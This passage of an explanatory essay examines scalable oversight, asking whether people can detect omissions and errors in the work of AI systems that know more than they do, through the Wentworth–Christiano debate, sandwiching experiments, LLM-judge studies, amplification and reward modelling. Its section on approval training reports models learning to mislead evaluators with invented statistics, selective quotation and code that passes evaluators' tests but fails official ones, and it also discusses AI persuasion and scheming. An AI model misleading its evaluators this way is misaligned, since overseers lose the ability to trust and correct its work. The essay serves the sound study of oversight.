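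Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied in the comments with the example of a pile of sand. He could make a pile more than 6 inches tall by making one 12 inches tall. If someone brought him a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, he would need very precise instruments to check that it was tall enough, but he could ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, if he asked for a program that halts and could not tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back.

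Wentworth replied that this works badly against an adversary, who would look for cases that fool the evaluator into thinking everything is fine. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano answered that if a single error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He conceded that checking is sometimes harder than doing and that security holes in software are extremely hard to find. But people can usually confirm a hole once someone points it out, and he thought this was what mattered for delegating work to AI.

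They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Wentworth said that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they could not recognise even when shown them, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano suggested looking at fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, if Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

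In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says he believes that research into almost anything he has bought, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He doesn't notice these flaws when he buys because he doesn't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

One of Wentworth's examples is the portable air conditioner. A unit with a single hose blows air out of the house, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who feels the cold air may never think of this. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that adding a second hose made much less difference than either Wentworth or Christiano had predicted, by the measure Wentworth had chosen in advance. He then concluded that this measure had mostly failed to measure what he wanted to know. Even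 a buyer who knew about the leak and ran an experiment had trouble working out how much it mattered.

Commenters on Wentworth's essay objected that he had argued against the claim that checking is easy, when the disputed claim was that checking is easier than doing. For example, people can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without being able to make one. Wentworth denied claiming that most important properties are hard to check, and he thought there was a real chance that AI would do most alignment work successfully. He argued that a single property that people need but cannot check may be enough to cause a disaster.

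Premise 4 is about whether the evaluator can do the checking. If a recommendation takes 1,000 hours of expert work to produce and 100 to check, checking is ten times easier, but a doctor with twenty minutes still cannot do it.

Christiano's policy of sending back anything doubtful works only if the evaluator has doubts. A treatment recommendation that omits a drug trial the patient could join looks just as complete as one for a patient with no trial to join, so the doctor has no reason to send it back.

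### Finding one omission and excluding them all

Multiplying the numbers in a list of the prime factors of 30 shows whether the list is complete. The list 2, 3 gives 6, so it is missing a factor, while 2, 3, 5 gives 30, so it is complete. A doctor has no similar calculation to show whether a list of the considerations in a treatment decision is complete.

Let *A* be the set of considerations that the system's output addresses, and let *M*(*c*) mean that consideration *c* matters to the decision. The claim that the output omits something is

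∃*c*: *M*(*c*) and *c* ∉ *A*,

and the claim that it omits nothing is

∀*c*: if *M*(*c*), then *c* ∈ *A*.

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". One example proves the first claim, but to prove the second, an evaluator has to rule out every consideration outside *A*.

Suppose the system recommends intensive chemotherapy and gives four reasons. The patient can expect to live fourteen months instead of eleven, her kidneys can tolerate the drugs, her daughter can drive her to the clinic, and the nausea usually responds to medication. The doctor checks all four and finds them correct. But they would still be correct if the treatment made the patient ineligible for a clinical trial in the spring, so checking them does not confirm the system's judgement of what matters.

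Facts can matter jointly, so the doctor might also have to check combinations. Thirty facts form 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations in all. She would also need a way to choose the thirty facts, and the frame problem applies to her as much as to the system.

An evaluator looking for omissions therefore has to do some of the work herself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging an answer against a given standard to recognising a face, and writing the standard from scratch to recalling everyone who was at a party. If someone mentioned the trial, the doctor might see at once that it matters, but she might never think of it herself.

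Fox, Markham and colleagues found a strong version of this asymmetry in language models (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). They tested eight ways of using a model to compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation it records. They added, changed or removed a fact in each note they altered, then measured how often the model scored the flawed note below the intact one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or changed facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

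Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Still, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with something missing and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. This was also an easier problem than the doctor's, because the transcript contained everything the note could have left out, and no such document exists for a treatment decision.

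People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught planted omissions in notes about as often as planted errors. The physicians probably had a good idea of what such a note should contain. They might do worse on decisions where few doctors know about the missing consideration.

Even after a reviewer finds a possible omission, someone still has to judge whether it matters. *One note in three* (2026) audited notes from three commercial AI systems and had a sceptical panel of models review every suspected failure. The panel confirmed 37 of 115 suspected errors in doses or measurements (32.2%). For the three types of failure that required a judgement about what the note ought to contain, including omissions, the confirmation rate was between a seventh and a fifth of that. According to the paper, the low rate for at least one of these types may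 reflect the panel's standards more than the notes. A reviewer who accepts only failures that can be confirmed from the text will dismiss some real omissions along with the false ones.

An evaluator doesn't need proof that nothing is missing, and a low enough probability will often do. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the recommendation omits something that matters. She searches, using a method that would find such an omission with probability *d*, and finds nothing. Assuming she never mistakes a trivial fact for an important one, the probability that something is missing becomes

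0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7].

If *d* is 0.9, this is about 4%. If *d* is 0.2, it is about 26%, and her search has told her very little.

Researchers can estimate *d* by planting flaws and counting how many an evaluator finds, as Leike proposed in his talk. But people can plant only omissions they have thought of, and these are probably easier to find than the rest. Training a system on approval also tends to leave the omissions that evaluators miss, so *d* may be lower for the omissions in its answers than for planted ones. Researchers use critics and opposing systems to try to raise *d*.

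### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

The calculation assumes that people can agree on what matters, and on a fuzzy task they may not. But fuzzy tasks aren't always hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people rarely misidentify one. Bowkis and colleagues put most writing in the same category, which may be why training on human feedback has worked well for it.

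The term "hard to supervise" has been applied to fuzzy tasks, but people's judgement can also be systematically wrong when the criteria are clear. The rules of Go determine who wins, yet some expert commentators thought one of AlphaGo's best moves was a mistake.

| | People judge the output reliably | People's judgement is systematically flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear criteria** | Checking a factorisation | Grading a superhuman program's Go moves by eye |
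| **No clear criteria** | Deciding whether a picture contains a bus | Deciding what a body of research implies |

Choosing the patient's treatment is fuzzy, because sensible doctors can disagree about how much three months of life are worth compared with staying clear-headed. But the choice is not necessarily hard to supervise, since a patient who knows what she wants and a doctor who knows all the options may judge a recommendation very well together. Supervision becomes hard when they tend to overlook the same kind of consideration, such as trials at other hospitals.

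Written criteria can make a vague task clearer. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade how important the same clinical details were, their agreement was 0.177, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written grading guide, agreement was 0.662, although that comparison also used different models and details. But if the guide had left out something that matters to patients, the graders could have agreed and still been wrong.

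Wentworth says he could not check even a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was best for him by his own long-term values, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A commenter replied that this has nothing to do with NP. If Wentworth could write down a function that scored each refrigerator and was quick to compute, a computer could easily score them all and pick the one with the highest score. He lacks that function, just as the doctor lacks an agreed utility for a clear head at home.

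In most fields, experience eventually corrects bad judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. Some questions can't be settled by experiment at all. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith considers "humans think about it" a comparatively weak way to evaluate research on such questions.

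An AI system could reduce how much people have to read by picking out the few papers that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its judgement of which papers are important.

### How a novice can recognise an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. He concludes that only another doctor could, because the test would have to be about health and disease. By the same reasoning, only another superhuman system could test a superhuman one.

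Alvin Goldman was more hopeful in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He identified five sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The doctor is an expert in medicine, but compared with the superhuman system she is in the novice's position.

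She may not be able to follow all of the system's arguments. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections, though he warned that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge. They are even less reliable in a system trained on people's approval, because training may have improved the replies more than the judgement behind them. And if nobody raises the trial as an objection, the system will never have to answer it.

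**Agreement** helps only when the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If the guru, *X*, asserts *H*, a follower's agreement adds nothing when

P(*Y* agrees | *X* asserts *H*, *H* is true) = P(*Y* agrees | *X* asserts *H*, *H* is false),

where *Y* is the follower. Ten copies of one AI system are not quite this bad, because they may give different answers to the same question. But they share the same parameters and training, so they are likely to miss the same things. If *n* systems each estimate a quantity, with equally large errors and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, their average is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. For ten copies with a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1.

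Disagreement between copies of a system is more useful than agreement. If the system recommends a different treatment when a doctor runs it again, she knows that at least one answer is wrong or that the choice is close. Systems from different developers should be more independent than copies, but they have learned from much of the same human writing and may have the same blind spots.

Assessments by qualified people work for human doctors because experienced doctors set and mark the examinations. No person is more skilled than a superhuman system at its task, and the answer keys used to test it may also have gaps. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes, of a kind researchers use as answer keys, with transcripts of the consultations. By their strict standard, every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger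 one 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A system graded against such notes could lose marks for including something important that the clinician had left out.

The doctor can use evidence about **interests and biases** to predict which way an adviser is likely to err. She would be wary of a consultant who recommended a drug made by the company that paid him. With an AI system, she can ask who built it, who profits from its recommendations and what its training rewarded. If training rewarded short, confident answers, she should expect the system to leave out complications. She still would not know which ones it had left out for this patient.

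A **track record** is the most promising of the five, because a novice can sometimes check a result without understanding how the expert reached it. In Goldman's example, someone who knows no astronomy cannot judge the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. A novice can check the system's survival predictions in the same way, at least for the treatment each patient receives.

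Later events only partly reveal whether a system judged correctly which considerations matter. Suppose it recommends intensive chemotherapy without mentioning that this would disqualify the patient from a trial in the spring. If the trial turns her away for that reason, her doctor learns that the recommendation left something out. If neither of them ever hears of the trial, the case is recorded as a success. Hospitals could catch more omissions by asking patients a year later what they wish someone had told them, but patients could name only the things they had since found out.

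## How well people judge systems that know more than they do

Researchers can measure how often evaluators miss something only if they know the right answer when the evaluators do not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to arrange this with existing systems. Her example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had learned from far more writing about illness than most people ever read but answered health questions much as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to practise getting the best advice out of such a model, and telling whether they had got it, while knowing less than the model did.

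She called one version of this "sandwiching", because the system's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts supervise or train the system by any method they like, but without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good health advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would then assess the advice.

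Wentworth objected that any project scored only by human feedback was doomed, because training would select output that looked good to people. Such a project might even give the most impressive demonstrations, since its output would also look good to investors and engineers. Sandwiching avoids this problem because the experts have correct answers that were not used in training. Wentworth thought it the most promising part of Cotra's proposal, but he gave an 80% chance that no method would work across different fields without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem yet, so nobody knew how hard it was. Wentworth answered that people had long experience with very similar problems, such as a business owner working with a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice, an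 owner who also knows the law will usually get a better contract.

Sandwiching also needs experts whose answers can be treated as correct. Another commenter asked what would happen if the non-experts mostly opposed abortion and the experts mostly supported it. In that case, a method that led the non-experts to the experts' answers would not clearly be a success. The cancer patient's treatment raises a milder version of this problem, because oncologists know more than she does about the drugs but less about how she wants to live.

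Once a system is better than everyone at a task, no group of people can grade its work. Cotra expected that a method that had worked in many fields and for people of many levels of ability would probably keep working at levels slightly above the best people.

### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of the experiment. Participants could talk to an Anthropic language model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other group answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

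| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task and left out the best performer. Without help, one of the two people left out had scored 84% on the exam questions, and the other had scored 89% on the story questions. Both already outperformed the model, so they could not count as non-experts, but leaving them out also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

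Participants learned after each question whether they were right, which people supervising a superhuman system couldn't count on. Even so, on the 84 exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

Participants learned to ask the model for single facts before asking the main question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the story questions, they asked for quotations and checked them against the text. The model helped least with questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, which come closest to judgments about what is important. One participant found that on these questions it tended to make things up or rely on weak evidence.

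Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this does not show that the conversations did harm. But the result fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's.

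A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose a participant knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Her accuracy without help is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and if this equals 57.2%, *k* is about 0.43. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right with probability *m* = 0.572 on those questions, her accuracy becomes

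*k* + (1 − *k*)*m* = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since people don't always know which questions they can answer correctly, and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. But people could have achieved the whole gain on the exam questions without any ability to judge the model's answers. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, but participants scored 77%, so they may have gained something there from checking the model's answers against the text.

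The strategy works only while people know things the system does not. A doctor whose relevant knowledge is all already in the system can match its accuracy by deferring to it, but cannot exceed it that way.

### Knowing that the system is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics the participants knew little about. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A doctor would probably believe the same of a system with an excellent record.

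In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have got 75% by always giving the model's own answers.

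Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192, or about 38%, answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions will not help against a system whose mistakes are consistent. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

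People had more time and better tools in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kind. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They averaged about 74%, so the research left them no more accurate than the model. Half of them also had a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written, and they did no better than the rest.

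On average, research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second batch of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Participants may have grown more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims, even if its conclusion did not follow from them. The doctor would make the same mistake if she confirmed all four reasons for intensive chemotherapy and therefore became more confident in the recommendation.

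Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the result suggests that people should do their own research before they read the system's answer.

If a person working alone is right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions. When they agree, they will be right 89% of the time. When they disagree, the model will be right only 53% of the time. Knowing where they agree doesn't by itself raise the person's overall accuracy, but it helps her see which answers need a second opinion. She loses much of this information if the model's answer has already influenced her research. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people and AI did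 worse together when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves.

### Training on approval

Premise 5 holds that training on approval rewards what looks important to the evaluator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a related claim, that such training can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs.

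For the stories, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other the preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written a couple of simple tests for each program.

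They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the results before and after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
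| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not trying less hard. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but its error was easier to find because the program was easier to read.

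The trained story model sometimes invented statistics, and sometimes supported a wrong answer by quoting the story selectively. Selective quotation is a form of omission, because the quotations can all be genuine and still leave out the passage that contradicts them.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. Neither reward model saw the stories, so neither could reliably reward correct answers, though both could still reward answers that sounded right.

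Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, and gave both that model and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgements or the other two cases, although they also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems. The original paper's first author told them that the reward models' information was limited on purpose, as it had been for human judges in an earlier study. They replied that the paper had not mentioned this and that the judges in the earlier study had other help.

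The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how developers normally train models, but better evidence about evaluators who lack the facts they need. A reward model that has never seen the story can't mark an answer down for ignoring details in it, much as a doctor who has never heard of the clinical trial can't mark an answer down for ignoring its results. When the reward model had the full story, training on approval made the answers more accurate.

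Even this comparison is uncertain. Chandna and colleagues also gave the newer model the shortened stories and again hid the stories from the reward model. The newer model learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as the original model's had. Hiding information from the reward model therefore doesn't always teach a model to mislead. Chandna and colleagues still think it's clear that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

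### Rating research ideas in advance

In the experiments so far, the evaluators were mostly non-experts or had very little time. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University had experts judge how promising ideas were, which is closer to judging what matters. Specialists in language processing compared research ideas written by other specialists with ideas generated by a language model, without being told which were which. They rated the model's ideas as more novel.

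Si and colleagues then tested how the ideas turned out, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either one of the model's ideas or a human one. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of these measures.

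The first reviewers apparently overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones, which is the kind of one-directional error premise 5 requires. If developers had trained a model on those first ratings, they would have rewarded it for making ideas look good on paper. The later scores are also an imperfect standard, because they depend partly on how well someone carried out each idea, and 43 projects is a small sample. But the study shows a way to check a judgement of importance without an answer key, which is to act on the judgement and then collect new ratings.

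### Persuasion

A system that is good at changing people's minds could make its own work harder to judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

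| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves and researched them for about eight hours. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

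Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

These results don't show that people are bad at judging truth. Policy questions have no answer key, and someone who changes her mind after reading several relevant facts may have a good reason. The ratings measure how far her opinion moved, whether or not the new opinion was better. The participants had also agreed to a short chat about policy, so they had much less reason to check what they read than an evaluator does.

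But the researchers assigned the positions the AI argued for, and it beat the human persuaders on all ten, so its success did not depend on first concluding that a position was right. If training on approval rewarded the same skill, a system could use it equally well to argue for a bad recommendation. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4, and someone evaluating a superhuman system may be in the same position.

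The experiments with shorter replies suggest limiting how much the system can write as a simple precaution. However, this could make omissions more common. If a doctor limits a recommendation to fifty words, the system may be less able to sway the doctor with a large number of facts, but it also has less room to mention the trial in the spring.

### Wrong answers and omissions

Almost all of this evidence is about wrong answers. In Bowman's and Recchia's experiments, the evaluators had a list of possible answers that always included the right one, so they didn't have to think of a possibility that nobody had mentioned. This probably made their task easier than the doctor's, yet participants in Recchia's experiments did no better than the model they were judging. The results are good evidence for premise 4 when people know little about a subject and have minutes to judge an answer, but weaker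 evidence for a specialist who can spend a week on it.

The evidence for premise 5 is weaker. The best-known experiment had serious flaws, and the corrected version suggests that approval can be a good guide when evaluators have the facts. Si's experts tended to err in the same direction, but nobody trained a model on their ratings.

None of these studies counted how often evaluators noticed that something important was missing. The selected quotations in Wen's experiment come closest, but Wen and colleagues counted how many wrong answers evaluators accepted, so their figures combine selected quotations with invented evidence and faulty reasoning. Some of the research ideas in Si's study may have seemed good because the proposal left out a difficulty, but the scores do not distinguish this from other causes. The earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues did count planted omissions, but its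 physicians were checking consultation notes, not the work of a system that knew more than they did.

A sandwiching experiment could measure omissions directly. Cancer specialists who know every open trial could write treatment recommendations and remove one decisive fact from half of them. Doctors without that knowledge would judge the recommendations, with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers would count how often the doctors asked about the missing fact. To test premise 5, they could then train a model on the doctors' approval and see whether its recommendations left out more of the facts the specialists considered decisive.

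## Splitting the judgement into parts that people can check

A doctor who can't judge a treatment recommendation as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it. She can ask how long the patient is likely to live under each treatment, how the patient would feel at home, and whether either treatment would rule out any options later. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones like these and combining the answers. Two proposals from 2018 would use decomposition to train AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

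### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method involves a person, *H*, and a model, *X*, whose answers are random at first.

1. *H* receives a question and asks a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of *X* answers the smaller question. *H* reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
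3. *H* combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts *X* to predict *H*'s final answer from the original question alone.

The steps then repeat with the improved *X*. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as a person answering questions with access to a model *M*, and describes the method as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

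In the first round, the copies of *X* are no help, so *H* answers a few simple questions alone and *X* learns to copy those answers. If *H* asks three smaller questions each time and *X* imitates perfectly, *X* next learns to match the work of four people, *H* and three copies of *H*. It matches 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people after the third round and 364 after the sixth. To save *H*'s time, a second model learns to ask the smaller questions and combine the answers as *H* does, and it produces the training data for *X*.

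Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and *X* has to give an item's position after, for example, 40 moves. That question can be split into where the item will be after 20 moves and where an item starting from there will be after 20 more. *X* learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a computer program did the splitting in place of a person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up real questions.

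On real questions, *H*'s judgement of what matters becomes part of the training, because *X*'s only measure of a good answer is the one implied by which questions *H* asks and how *H* combines the answers. In an example about choosing between two designs for a public transport system, *H* asks which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. *H* then has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Several levels down, a copy of *X* would have to answer which considerations are most important to each group of passengers, so splitting the question does not remove the need to judge importance.

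If *H* is a doctor who never asks what a treatment would rule out, she may recommend intensive chemotherapy without considering that it would rule out the drug trial in the spring. *X* then learns to give the same recommendation. Even if *X* could have identified the trial on its own, training would discourage it from mentioning the trial, because *H*'s answer did not. A general question about what could go wrong offers some protection only if the copy of *X* that answers it identifies the trial.

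### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting up the evaluation of an answer. Developers first use human feedback to train a system, *A*₁, on a task that people can judge unaided. *A*₁ then helps people evaluate the work of a more capable system, *A*₂, and their ratings train *A*₂'s reward model. *A*₂ helps them evaluate *A*₃, and so on.

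Leike and colleagues give the example of training a system to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take a person too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The person combines their reports into a rating.

The assistants have to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the assistants neglect some aspect of the result, the new system may push it in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. Suppose the assistants check a treatment recommendation for survival, side effects and travel, but not for which later options it rules out. The ratings then give no credit for keeping a patient eligible for trials. If the treatments with the longest predicted survival also tend to exclude patients from trials, training will favour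 exclusion even though nobody wanted it.

Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose how to split up the evaluation and another point out what the split omits. The second system would need to be able to recognise what matters. Developers could also judge a split by later real-world results, but in medicine these may take years. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one system's small mistakes would grow as it helped to train the next.

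Developers of AI agents that delegate work to copies of themselves face a similar problem. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewarding an agent for solving its subtasks doesn't show whether it created the right ones, even though the choice of subtasks often determines whether the whole task succeeds.

### Summarising books

A short summary of a novel has to leave out almost everything, so writing one mostly means judging what is important. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used decomposition to train versions of GPT-3 to summarize books. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

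Wu and colleagues used a simple program to cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. For later passages, its input also included summaries of earlier ones. Hired evaluators wrote example summaries and chose the better summary from pairs written by the model, and Wu and colleagues trained the model on both. The evaluators didn't need to read the book, because they compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, which was often a set of other summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that each rating would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had come from someone who had read the whole book.

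The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. They often left out important details and tended to read like lists of events.

Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* was one of the books. The best summary from a model trained only to imitate human summaries mentioned a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, but not Obama's election victory or his marriage. The best one from a model also trained on evaluators' choices began with his victory and covered his healthcare law and the killing of Osama bin Laden. In this case at least, training on those choices seems to have made the model better at selecting what mattered.

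Splitting the book also caused mistakes that better judgement of each passage would not have prevented. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

Wu and colleagues also worried about details that become important only later, as in a mystery. Suppose the gardener has mud on his boots in chapter 2, and in chapter 30 the detective finds footprints under a window. A good summary of chapter 2 would probably leave out the boots, since they don't seem important yet. When the model summarizes chapter 30, its input includes the earlier summaries, but they don't mention the boots. Anyone who rated the final summary by comparing it with the summaries it was made from would not know that anything was missing.

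A theme can disappear in the same way. If a wife's resentment shows only in one small remark per chapter, every chapter summary may reasonably omit the remark, and the summary of the book will then omit the resentment. Wu and colleagues thought a system that learned how to split each task might do better than their fixed program, but might still miss themes spread thinly through a book.

The same can happen when a doctor divides up the work on her patient's case. One assistant summarises the medical history and leaves out an old infection that has no bearing on either treatment. Another summarises the trial in the spring and leaves out a rule excluding people who have had that infection, because it applies to so few patients. Both summaries seem fine, but the doctor can't tell from them that her patient is ineligible. She could find out by asking the first assistant about infections, but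 nothing in the summaries gives her a reason to.

Later models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs to split it up for them. People still have limited time to check long work, but splitting it up for them can also fail. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks focused on what a conversation was about rather than on whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

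### When the parts still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting may not be enough for the task that concerns them most, judging whether a new AI system is safe. They imagine each generation of AI agents researching whether the next generation is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming.

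Researchers can't test this directly by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They must judge how much this evidence reveals about the new system, then combine many such findings. Bowkis and colleagues consider both steps fuzzy and hard to supervise, whether people or AI systems carry them out.

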